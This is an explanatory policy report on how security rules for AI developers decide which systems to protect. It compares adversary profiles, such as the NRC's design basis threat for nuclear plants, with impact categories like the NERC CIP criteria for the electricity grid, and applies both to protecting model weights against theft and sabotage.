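# Adversary profiles and capability thresholds: how security rules decide which AI systems to protect

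## What does a security rule have to decide, and what are the two ways to decide it?

Security rules for artificial intelligence (AI) require developers to protect their AI systems against theft and sabotage. Such a rule may be a law, an industry standard or a company's own binding policy. Whoever writes the rule must decide which systems it covers and how strong their protection must be, and regulators of older industries have two methods for doing so. One is to describe an attacker that the defences must withstand, as nuclear regulators do. The other is to sort systems by the harm that would result if someone compromised them, as the rules for the electricity grid do. AI rules often use a variant of the second method, in which a model's abilities, or the amount of computation used to train it, are used as a proxy for harm that nobody has yet observed.

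The case for a security rule is that a company has little reason to pay to prevent all the damage from a break-in when it would bear only part of it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared American security regimes in industries from nuclear power to payment cards, and found that the regimes' founders thought market forces too weak to produce adequate safeguards. AI developers have a strong commercial interest in keeping their models from being stolen, but they are also racing one another, and a developer that expects its rivals to spend less on security may do the same. Mitch and colleagues concede that the comparison with older industries is loose. There is little precedent for a security lapse at a private AI company causing large-scale harm, so how strict a rule should be depends heavily on how policymakers judge the risk.

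### What there is to protect

The main asset to protect is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. According to RAND (2024), a report by an American non-profit research organisation, the weights are a good target because a thief needs much less than a rival building an equivalent model. The rival needs computing power, data and know-how, and reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power to run the copy, which RAND put at under half a cent for roughly 750 words, and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. Training has since become more expensive, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind the most powerful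 models in the billions of dollars.

The public has an interest in protecting AI models from theft because of what a thief could do with a stolen one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious actors could strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and they would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push a legitimate developer towards caution. The developer's lost revenue would not by itself justify a public rule.

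A developer also has training code and methods, training data, and the running service through which customers reach the model. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend. Weights take up terabytes, so a bulk transfer is easy to notice, and few uses require reading the full set. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and much training data comes from public sources. These reasons concern what a company can feasibly protect. They do not show that the other assets matter less, and a rule that covers only weights leaves training methods exposed.

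A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights, by training its own model on the outputs of the running service. This is called distillation. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that senior US officials called it "stealing" in July 2026, while considering how to respond to Chinese companies that had distilled American models. RAND lists distillation among its 38 ways to steal a model's weights. A rule that uses the word "theft" therefore has to specify whether it covers distillation.

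Theft is only one kind of attack. An attacker can also tamper with the weights, data or code so that the model behaves differently, possibly without the owner noticing. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a compromised model producing false or misleading outputs for officers planning a military operation. A third kind of attack, disruption, makes the system unavailable. A defence against one kind of attack can make another easier. Spare copies of the weights in several data centres help a service survive disruption, but RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as one route to theft. This conflict matters in practice because, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out, developers serve their models from rented processors and shared data centres in many places. RAND's study covers only theft, not integrity or availability, so a regulator who adopts its recommendations would need further measures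 against sabotage.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, but a leak need not involve a break-in. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. They reached customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). Investigators attributed the initial intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Criminal groups are therefore worth planning for, as well as foreign intelligence services.

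### Scope and protection level

The scope of a rule is the set of systems or organisations it covers. The protection level is how strong the security of a covered system must be. The two are easy to confuse. A legislator who writes that every model above a certain size needs "adequate" security has set the scope but left the protection level to whoever interprets "adequate". American rules for chemical plants made the two decisions separately. They applied only to sites holding certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, and they required each of those sites to meet a list of security objectives. Setting the scope also means deciding what to exclude. RAND excludes models whose weights the developer has already published, since guarding one copy of a public file against theft achieves nothing.

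An adversary profile is a written description of the attacker a defence must withstand, covering their numbers, skills, tools, money, time and inside help. Nuclear regulators call theirs the design basis threat, and RAND's five Security Levels for model weights correspond to five classes of attacker. For AI, Mitch and colleagues sketch a standard under which developers must stop sophisticated nation-state actors from reaching, copying out or altering the weights. This is a thin profile because it includes a type of attacker but no budget, time or degree of inside help, which a tester would have to supply.

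An impact category is a class of systems defined by the harm that would follow if somebody stole, altered or disabled them. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for use by US federal agencies, sorts those services into low, moderate and high impact by the likely consequences of a breach.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which stronger duties begin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to tighten security once it sees evidence that its models are "proficient" at certain listed threats. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), used as a proxy for capability. In the illustrative scheme of Mitch and colleagues, the strictest tier begins above 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute threshold tracks harm only indirectly, because capability is itself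 a proxy for the damage someone could do with the model.

### What each method fixes

The usual way to break down a security risk is to multiply three things. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, part of the training material of the US emergency management agency, gives them as threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat here means the chance that somebody attempts the attack. Vulnerability, in the Department of Homeland Security definition that IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)* reproduces, is the likelihood that an attack succeeds, given an attempt. Because both depend so much on who is attacking, it helps to do the multiplication separately for each class of attacker and add up the results:

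**Risk = Σ (chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does)**

where the sum runs over classes of attacker.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal group has a 50% chance of trying to steal a certain model over a year and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries, and that the theft would do 20 units of harm. The group contributes 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 1 to the risk. A foreign intelligence service has only a 20% chance of trying, but it would succeed half the time and do 100 units of harm, so it contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. The total is 11. Halving the criminals' chance of success would reduce the total by 0.5, while halving the intelligence service's would reduce it by 5. For a minor model whose theft would do a hundredth as much harm, with the same probabilities, the total would be 0.11, and even perfect security could remove no more than that.

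An adversary profile addresses an attack's chance of success by specifying which attackers the developer must be able to stop. The developer has to prepare as if each of them were certain to attack, but has no duty to stop attackers beyond the profile, however likely they are to attack. Someone still has to judge how small a chance of success counts as "withstanding" an attacker, and whether the harm justifies the expense. A profile contains no information about harm, so in the example above the developer would need the same defences for the minor model as for the major one.

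With an impact category, the drafter specifies the level of harm instead, usually in broad bands, and somebody still has to judge who might attack and which defences would stop them. A capability threshold specifies an estimated level of harm, based on what testers find the model can do. A compute threshold replaces the testers' judgement with a figure that the developer can estimate from its training records. This moves the uncertainty to an earlier point, when the regulator has to judge how well the figure tracks harm.

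None of these methods gives a firm estimate of the chance of an attempt, which is also the weakest part of the formula. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sound way to think about risk but rejected simply multiplying them to calculate the risk of terrorism. Multiplication works well for floods, but attackers look for the weakest target, so a change in one term alters the others. Conditional probabilities can partly correct for this, but they do not easily capture how defenders and attackers respond to each other's choices. The Council also noted that FEMA had cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some of its grant programmes so that its priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers.

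The same objection applies to AI. A more capable model is a more attractive target, so the chance of an attempt rises along with the harm, and better defences at one developer may send attackers to another. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which part of the risk a rule affects than for producing a reliable number.

### Why "profile or threshold" is often a false choice

The grid below sets systems, by the harm their compromise could cause, against attackers, by skill. The entries show one possible rule.

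| Harm if someone compromises the system | Lone hackers | Organised criminals | Well-funded state services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (a shop's chatbot) | Basic precautions | Developer's choice | No duty |
| Serious (a model handling hospital records) | Must withstand | Must withstand | No duty |
| Catastrophic (a model able to help build a biological weapon) | Must withstand | Must withstand | Must withstand, with state help |

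An impact category, capability threshold or compute threshold determines which AI systems a rule protects, while an adversary profile determines which attackers it protects them against. A drafter needs both to require protection against state intelligence services for the most dangerous models but not for a chatbot. Mitch and colleagues combine them by proposing that all covered developers meet baseline controls, but that only those above the highest compute threshold plan to defend against nation-states. The company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also uses both, since a finding about capability triggers measures against non-state attackers and, eventually, states.

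The choice between the two methods matters when a drafter uses one of them for both jobs. American rules for classified information come close to using impact alone. Officials label material Confidential, Secret or Top Secret by the damage that disclosure could do, and the rules then set detailed procedures for handling it. Officials have to do any thinking about spies earlier, when they write the procedures. A drafter could also use an adversary profile for both jobs. A legislator could require every AI developer to withstand a state intelligence service, which would impose the whole right-hand column on the shop's chatbot. Alternatively, the law could cover only developers that such services are likely to target. The second option sounds more sensible, but its scope would depend on intelligence about foreign intentions that a company will seldom have and a government may be unwilling to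 disclose.

### Who is covered, who pays and what is left to the state

Lowering the line between rows brings in more developers, usually those least able to pay. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the security rules for defence and classified work a significant barrier to entering that market. Moving the line between columns to the right mostly affects the large developers that are already covered. They would have to pay for stronger defences and probably accept slower research, because strict access controls hinder researchers.

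No company can buy protection against every way of stealing a model's weights. RAND's list of 38 includes armed break-in and military takeover. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society, concludes that nation-state threats exceed what a single company can handle. It calls for governments to share classified intelligence with developers and to invest in protections that make no commercial sense for one firm. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could gain from such spending. RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations with that conflict in mind.

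In December 2026, the Financial Times cited security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to ProtoThema. This suggests that they can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. Anthropic replied that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security and requires co-operation between government and industry. An adversary profile that stops at organised crime would leave defence against those states to the government. If the profile includes them, developers must pay for defences against attackers with military budgets, unless the public covers part of the cost.

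## How does a prescribed adversary work in nuclear regulation?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear power plants in the United States. Since the 1970s it has prescribed an adversary that plants must defend against, called the design basis threat, and it uses mock attacks to test the plants' own guards against that adversary. The NRC has also had to decide where a plant owner's duty to defend the plant ends and the government's begins, a question that arises for AI developers too.

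The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC little guidance. It requires that the operation of a licensed plant provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, but it does not define the phrase. Judge Hall's majority opinion in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall and Thomas, 2009), a challenge to the design basis threat, reviews how earlier courts read the phrase. Adequate protection does not mean absolute protection. The NRC may not consider cost when it decides what is adequate, but it may when it requires more than adequate protection. The ban on considering cost later became central to a dispute over how strong the prescribed adversary should be.

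### Which facilities the profile covers

The type of facility and the category of nuclear material determine whether a licensee has to plan for the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Design Basis Threat* (2007) contains two profiles. The profile for radiological sabotage (an attack meant to release radioactive material) generally applies to power reactors and Category I fuel cycle facilities. Category I facilities handle more than a set quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials most useful in a weapon. These facilities must also plan for the second profile, which covers theft or diversion. Research and test reactors are exempt.

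These categories resemble impact categories because they rank material by the harm a thief could do with it. They also affect how strong the prescribed attacker is. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reports that facilities holding weapon-usable material face a more demanding profile than power plants do. NRC officials told GAO that the theft of such material could do much more harm than sabotage at a power plant, and that thieves would need greater capabilities than saboteurs because they also have to get out.

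Fixed categories sometimes fit a case poorly. In 2005 the NRC allowed Duke Energy to test four assemblies of mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, at its Catawba power plant. The fuel met the criteria for the theft profile, but NRC staff thought it would be unattractive to thieves because the assemblies were so heavy and the plutonium in them so dilute. The agency therefore exempted the plant from several of the applicable rules.

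Categories can also leave gaps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rewrite of the security rules, traces the requirements for Category II material, which is of moderate strategic significance, to 1979. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency ordered extra security at Category I and III fuel facilities. Only non-power reactors held Category II quantities at the time, and the agency dealt with those through letters to individual operators. It never wrote additional measures for the category as a whole, although some new reactor types will use Category II fuel.

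### What the NRC publishes and what it keeps secret

The public part of the profile, section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1), describes the attackers in general terms. They are willing to "kill or be killed", know which equipment to aim for, and may have active or passive help from an insider. They can travel by land or water and may use a vehicle bomb or a cyberattack. The NRC puts the number of attackers, the size of the bomb and the exact weapons in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with clearance and a need to know may read.

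This arrangement lets the NRC change the details without a new rulemaking, as long as they stay within the scope of the published text. The agency reviews the threat with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. According to GAO, these reviews happen twice a year, but the NRC changed the profile only twice between the late 1970s and 2006.

The standard is hard to judge from outside because the NRC withholds the detailed profile, the plants' security plans and the results of the mock attacks. GAO observed that this secrecy had made it difficult for the agency to answer public concern about the plants' safety. A reader of section 73.1 cannot tell whether the prescribed force is large or small, or whether the NRC has since changed its size.

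### From the profile to a tested plan

Each licensee decides how to stop the prescribed attackers. It writes a physical security plan, a plan for training and qualifying its guards, and a contingency plan for responding to an attack. These documents describe the site's layout and barriers, the minimum number of guards protecting vital areas, and what the guards would do in each kind of attack the profile covers. The NRC reviews and approves them. When the agency strengthened the profile in April 2003, it gave plants a year to submit new plans and another six months to carry them out.

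The NRC mostly leaves the choice of defences to the licensee, so plants with different terrain and buildings can meet the same standard in different ways. It still imposes many detailed requirements alongside the profile, including a minimum of ten armed responders at each power plant. The four sites GAO visited had added barriers, detection equipment and guards, arranged in several layers that intruders would have to get through. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, put the cost of all security improvements since September 2001 at over $1.2 billion, or roughly $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

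The NRC checks the plans in two ways. Its inspectors spend about 136 hours a year at each site on "baseline" inspections, which cover areas such as training, equipment and access controls. It also stages "force-on-force" inspections, which typically include three mock attacks over three days. A professional team plays the attackers and tries to reach a "target set", the minimum equipment that saboteurs would have to disable to cause a release of radiation. The team may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the profile. The guards pass if they keep the attackers from disabling the target set. They do not have to defeat the attackers, because that could require offensive tactics that private guards are not legally allowed to use.

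These tests find weaknesses. At one inspection that GAO observed, the plant's ability to defend itself was "at best questionable". At another mock attack, though, the guards may have known the scenario in advance because of a lapse in protecting it. Plants also simulated calling local police, so the exercises did not directly test the police response. After 2001 the NRC began testing each site every three years instead of every eight, and used laser equipment to simulate weapons more realistically. By November 2005 it had tested 20 of the 65 sites against the new profile, and GAO thought it was too early to conclude that all of them could meet it.

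A plant that passes the exercise shows that it can stop the attackers in the profile, on that day and under the exercise's rules. How the NRC chose those attackers determines whether they are the right ones to test against.

### How the NRC revised the profile after 2001

GAO could study the choice in some detail because it had access to the restricted documents and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had served at the time. It found the process "generally logical and well defined". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's threat analysts reviewed intelligence on terrorist attacks worldwide and screened each capability they found. They discarded those more likely to belong to a foreign military than to a terrorist group. For the rest, they asked what kind of group had used the capability, how often, in what sort of country and against how well defended a target. They then recommended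 additions to the commissioners, who decided by majority vote.

The analysts had little direct evidence, because most terrorist attacks had taken place abroad and almost no intelligence concerned nuclear plants. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number, but reasoned that a larger group would be more likely to be caught before it could strike. Intelligence officials whom GAO consulted had no information that contradicted this, but pointed out how uncertain it was.

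The difficulty arose when the analysts sent a draft to interested parties, including the nuclear industry, and collected their replies while still working on the threat assessment. The table shows what happened to the industry's main objections.

| Feature of the attacker | Industry's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Such a large bomb was unlikely, and some sites had too little land for barriers | Reduced to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
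| Weapons | Some were too costly to defend against, or were those of an enemy state | Removed several and kept others | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence was available | Kept | Kept, but plants may reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring staff |

The industry estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site between $1 million and $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It estimated that defending against the violent insider would cost each site $2 million to $8 million for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff, or $325 million a year for staff across 65 sites.

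NRC officials told GAO that they had made the changes because of further analysis, not because the industry objected. GAO did not dispute this, but concluded that the process created the appearance of industry influence. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee*, from the non-profit watchdog Project on Government Oversight, went further and called the industry's influence inappropriate. The evidence about that influence is inconclusive. The staff overruled the industry on the insider and on at least one weapon, which suggests that they were not simply taking instructions. But they adopted the industry's figure for the vehicle bomb, and the commissioners later removed the weapon that the staff had defended.

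GAO was more critical of the commissioners. They had removed two weapons despite strong intelligence for including them, and gave no reason in the document summarising their decision. They also had no written criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against, or whether to consider cost, and GAO recommended that they adopt some. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

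GAO lists both of its recommendations on the process as implemented. The NRC separated the threat analysts from the staff who first evaluate comments from industry. For the recommendation on criteria, GAO cites the 2007 rule. But in that rule the NRC rejected "detailed, prescriptive criteria" as unduly restrictive, so the commissioners do not appear to have the list of weighted factors that GAO had asked for.

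### What changed in the 2007 rule

The NRC had imposed the 2003 profile by order, without public comment. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and a Californian organisation called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace sued over this, and dropped out of court only when the agency agreed to hold a rulemaking. Congress then intervened as well. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005 it directed the NRC to revise the profile and to consider twelve factors:

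- the events of September 11, 2001;
- physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats;
- attacks by several coordinated teams with many members;
- help from several employees of the plant;
- suicide attacks;
- attacks by water and by air;
- large explosives and other modern weapons;
- attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant;
- fires, especially long ones;
- attacks on shipments of spent fuel by several teams;
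- the adequacy of emergency planning around the plant;
- theft or diversion of nuclear material.

The first profile, in 1977, covered only individuals and groups with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. In 1994, after an intruder entered a plant and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center, the NRC added vehicles and vehicle bombs. Under the 2007 rule, attackers may now operate as "multiple groups attacking through multiple entry points", as a single group, or as individuals, whichever suits them best. The NRC also added boats and boat bombs, and made cyberattack an explicit part of the profile. It removed a reference to a single insider so that its restricted documents can allow for more than one.

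Several people who commented on the draft wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number who carried out the hijackings of September 2001. The NRC replied that official sources disagreed on how to count the hijackings. The US government's annual terrorism report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI treated them as one act by four teams. The agency had instead analysed the size of the groups in hundreds of attacks, including the few very large ones. It explained that it did not mean the profile to represent the worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks somebody can imagine.

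In 2009 the NRC issued a separate rule for cyberattacks, 10 CFR 73.54. A plant must protect the computers and networks that serve safety, security and emergency functions against attacks up to and including the design basis threat. Which systems the rule covers again depends on what would happen if they failed, while the level of protection depends on the prescribed attacker.

Of 919 public comments, about 820 supported protecting reactors from aircraft with a barrier of steel beams and cables, or something similar. The NRC declined to require one and left air attacks out of the profile. It argued that stopping an aircraft in flight would take military weapons, and that other federal agencies were responsible for aviation security and air defence. It had separately ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from large fires and explosions, and had concluded from its engineering studies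 that an airliner was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

### How much can a private guard force do?

The NRC justified leaving out aircraft with a more general principle. It wrote that the profile rests on "adversary characteristics against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". Guards can generally use only weapons that civilians may own, so it would be unreasonable to prescribe an attacker whom only the military could stop. Some commenters thought the government should then take over guarding the plants. The NRC answered that it had no power to do this, and that federal guards working alongside company staff would confuse the chain of command in an emergency.

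It also would not define exactly where the company's responsibility stops. It expected guards to resist any attack, even one beyond the profile, with gradually decreasing effectiveness, while police and federal forces came to help. This makes some practical sense, since a guard facing intruders cannot know whether they exceed the profile. But it does not settle who must pay for and rehearse the defence against a stronger attacker.

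Critics argued that "reasonable" was another word for affordable. The NRC denied this, since considering cost would have been illegal in a rule about adequate protection. It conceded only that the relative costs of different ways of complying might play a part in its restricted documents and guidance. GAO's account of the 2003 decision casts some doubt on the denial. The commissioners had a summary of the industry's cost estimates. When they removed one of the weapons, they asked staff to study the cost of defending against it, and a commissioner who wanted to keep that weapon or the other one told GAO he considered the defence affordable. The commissioners clearly knew what the options would cost, but this doesn't prove that cost decided the outcome, and without written criteria an outsider cannot tell how much it mattered.

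Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the State of New York took the argument to court. Public Citizen argued in its brief that the profile should not depend on what private guards can reasonably do. The court rejected the challenge in July 2009. Writing for the majority, Hall found no basis in the record for the claim about cost and reasoned that a limit on the size of a private force could reflect how hard it is to maintain a "standing army" at a plant. Hall also noted that Congress had told the NRC only to consider including air attacks in the profile. Hall considered an aircraft more like a missile than a truck, because guards can confront people who drive at a plant but cannot stop an aircraft without anti-aircraft weapons.

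Thomas agreed that the private-guard standard was lawful but dissented on aircraft. Several studies in the record, some of them commissioned by the NRC, suggested that certain plants might not withstand the impact of an airliner, and the agency had not mentioned them. It had also required barriers against truck bombs in 1994, so Thomas saw no good reason for refusing to consider barriers against aircraft. His argument seems stronger on this point, because a steel barrier needs no weapons, and the legal limits on private guards therefore do not explain why a company could not build one. The majority answered that the NRC considers barriers only after it has put a threat into the profile, and that the 1994 barriers went beyond adequate protection. Courts defer heavily to agencies on technical matters, so the ruling that the NRC's explanation was legally sufficient does not show that the agency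 had set the limit in the right place.

### Enemies of the United States

An older rule, now 10 CFR 50.13, also limits what plants must do. The government adopted it in 1967, amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. It excuses licensees from protecting a plant against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". A federal court upheld the rule in 1968, accepting that designing reactors to withstand the full range of modern weapons was impracticable and that the whole nation shares the risk of enemy attack.

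Read literally, "other person" could cover any terrorist group, which would leave few attacks for the design basis threat to cover. The NRC has avoided this by looking at what attackers can do instead of who they are. As Hall quotes it, the profile "does not focus on the identity, sponsorship, or nationality of the adversaries". If private guards can reasonably be expected to stop a certain kind of attack, the plant must prepare for it, even if the attackers might count as enemies of the state. The agency had already used this reasoning in 1994, when the industry argued that section 50.13 excused it from defending against vehicle bombs. The NRC answered that building a vehicle barrier is practical, unlike stopping a missile.

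The distinction has been less clear in practice. In 2003 the industry objected that some of the proposed weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, and one commissioner gave the same reason for removing two of them. The commissioners asked their lawyers how to tell which features of an attack belong to an enemy state, but GAO reported that the resulting paper was an analysis, not something for the commissioners to adopt. In 2026 the NRC referred to the profile's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors". So a government's agents could fall within the profile if they attacked with modest means, but the NRC has not designed it around what a capable state could do.

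### The Department of Energy's version

The Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons sites, has its own design basis threat. In 2006, GAO compared it with the NRC's for facilities where the main danger was radiological sabotage. The two agencies had used similar intelligence about the size of terrorist groups and vehicle bombs, but the department's profile included weapons and other capabilities that the NRC's did not. Adding these to the NRC's profile would have required substantially more security at power plants. The difference therefore seems to come more from judgements about what to demand of an operator than from differing views of the threat.

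The department also prescribed a stronger attacker for sites that store nuclear weapons or weapon material, because it considered the theft or detonation of a weapon "orders of magnitude" worse than sabotage. It replaced the design basis threat with a Graded Security Protection policy in 2008 and returned to a design basis threat in 2016.

### Changes since the 2025 reform order

The NRC has begun to give more weight to consequences. In March 2026 it issued Part 53, a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors that includes what it calls "graded security requirements". A plant licensed under Part 53 can follow physical security rules written for new designs, and the cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.110, bases the level of protection on the potential consequences of a cyberattack. The reasoning is that some new reactors would release much less radiation than existing ones, or would release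 it only after many safeguards had failed, and that designers can build in security from the start.

The NRC is now revising its security rules more broadly to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks", as President Trump directed in Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. Its proposal, published in June 2026, would keep the design basis threat but change what a plant must prevent. The current rule requires guards to protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, a plant could instead show that no attack within the profile would release radiation above set doses.

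To do so it would look for "achievable target sets", meaning equipment that the prescribed attackers could disable, with a release above the limit as the unavoidable result. The outcome would determine the plant's duties:

- If it has no such equipment, even without counting on guards, operators or alarms, most of the physical security rule would not apply. Duties such as cybersecurity and staff screening would remain.
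- If it has none only because guards or operators would step in, it could limit its security programme to making sure that they do.
- If it does have such equipment, it would have to meet the rule in full.

At present, the type of facility determines whether a reactor needs a guard force, and the adversary profile determines how strong that force must be. Under the proposal, the profile would also help determine whether a reactor needs guards at all. If the NRC underestimated the attackers, it could then leave some plants with no guards, in addition to the existing risk of leaving some with too few.

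Existing plants could keep their present arrangements, but they too would gain flexibility. The NRC would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and let a plant rely partly on police, or entirely on them with the commissioners' approval. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack run by the plant once every three years instead of once a year. The general standard would change from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance", terms the commissioners have regarded as equivalent since 2016. The agency estimates that the whole package, which also covers areas such as drug testing and fatigue, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

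In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Chairman Ho Nieh argued that the existing rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was "simply to save reactor owners money" and that plants would become more vulnerable to attack. Lighter rules are easier to justify for a reactor that cannot release much radiation than for an older one that would hold fewer drills. The NRC bases the proposed cut in drills on the good record of existing plants, and it has asked for comments on whether the cut should also apply to new operators, who have no such record.

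Other changes go in the same direction. In February 2026 the NRC abandoned three planned security rules for spent fuel and a waste repository, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). The NRC also requires designers of new reactors to assess the impact of an aircraft, but it has proposed letting that rule expire in January 2027, as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports. It adopted the rule in 2009 as an extra margin of safety, after leaving aircraft out of the adversary profile. The main security proposal was still not final in October 2026, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different measure as the first major change to reactor rules completed under the executive order.

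## How have impact categories worked for the electricity grid?

Regulators of the American electricity grid choose what to protect by how much the power supply depends on it and, unlike the NRC, do not specify an attacker to defend against. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit whose members include utilities, regulators and electricity customers, writes mandatory security standards called Critical Infrastructure Protection, or NERC CIP. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve the standards before they become binding, and can direct NERC to revise them. They apply to the "bulk electric system", roughly the power plants, high-voltage lines and control centres that serve whole regions. Nuclear plants generally follow the NRC's cybersecurity rules instead.

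FERC approved the first eight cybersecurity standards in January 2008. NERC has since twice replaced its method for choosing which systems to protect. In 2026, FERC approved stronger protection for the systems that the current method ranks lowest.

### Letting each utility choose

In the first three versions, a standard called CIP-002 determined whether the other standards applied. Each utility had to devise its own method of assessing risk and use it to list its "critical assets", meaning facilities whose loss would affect the reliability or operability of the grid. It then listed the computers essential to running those facilities. Only the listed computers needed the protections in the other standards, and they needed all of them. Utilities therefore had a financial reason to identify no critical assets, because a utility that identified none had no further protections to apply.

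NERC surveyed utilities about the second half of 2008. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer, reported that only 31% of separate companies had identified at least one critical asset, and only 23% had identified a critical computer. Assante partly expected the low totals, because most of the smaller companies on NERC's register own nothing that deserves the highest priority. The figures for companies with larger equipment were more worrying. Only 29% of power plant owners and operators and fewer than 63% of transmission line owners had identified a critical asset.

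Assante thought the cause might be how engineers think about the grid. They design it to survive the loss of any single element, however large, so they see few elements as critical. This approach works well for storms and equipment failures, which mostly strike at random. But an attacker who gets into a network can disable many facilities at once, or deliberately operate them wrongly, which may do more damage than switching them off. Assante suspected that utilities had started by assuming that nothing was critical and then added assets to the list. In the letter, he recommended that they instead treat every asset as critical until they could show that it was not.

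The survey was weaker evidence than its percentages suggest. FERC (2009) pointed out in a letter that the survey gave a small company the same weight as one with many generating units. The results therefore didn't show what share of the country's generating capacity the 29% owned, or what share they had listed as critical. FERC still considered the gap serious.

FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011), which proposed changing how utilities identify critical assets, reported that utilities had classified only half of their substations of 300 kilovolts (kV) and above as critical in 2009. The results also varied by region, which suggests that they depended partly on who did the assessing. NERC reviewed the methods of many utilities of different sizes and concluded that these methods generally missed some critical assets. FERC added that one utility's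 weak method could endanger others, because the grid's control systems are connected and an intruder can enter through the least protected one.

### Seventeen bright-line criteria

A bright-line criterion is a fixed, checkable test that leaves the regulated firm no discretion. NERC wrote 17 of them for version 4 of the standards, and utilities were to use them as a checklist once a year. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), the final rule approving them, describes several. A facility would count as critical if it was, for example:

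- a group of generating units at one plant with a combined capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts (MW);
- a transmission facility operating at 500 kV or more;
- a transmission facility operating at 300 kV or more, at a substation connected at that voltage to at least three others;
- a "blackstart" unit, which the local grid operator's plan relies on to restart the system after a blackout;
- a power plant that grid planners had already found necessary to avoid serious reliability problems in the long term.

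The 1,500 MW figure comes from the spare capacity that grid operators keep ready for emergencies. A balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply to demand in an area, must keep enough to cover its most severe possible single loss. NERC's drafters looked at the largest of these reserves across all regions and arrived at 1,500 MW. A bigger sudden loss could exceed an operator's reserve. The drafters checked the figure against government data on power plants and estimated that it would apply to about 146 generators, with 29% of installed US capacity.

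Within such a plant, version 4 covered only computers that several units shared and that could disrupt 1,500 MW or more within 15 minutes. A system controlling the coal supply might be essential to the plant, but version 4 would not cover it because its failure would take longer than 15 minutes to reduce output.

NERC asked utilities what the new criteria would change. The table gives some of the results that FERC reported.

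| Facilities classified as critical | Under utilities' own methods | Under the 17 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Control centres | 425 | 553 |
| Substations of 500 kV and above | 270 | 437 |
| Share of substations of 300 kV and above | 50% | 70% |

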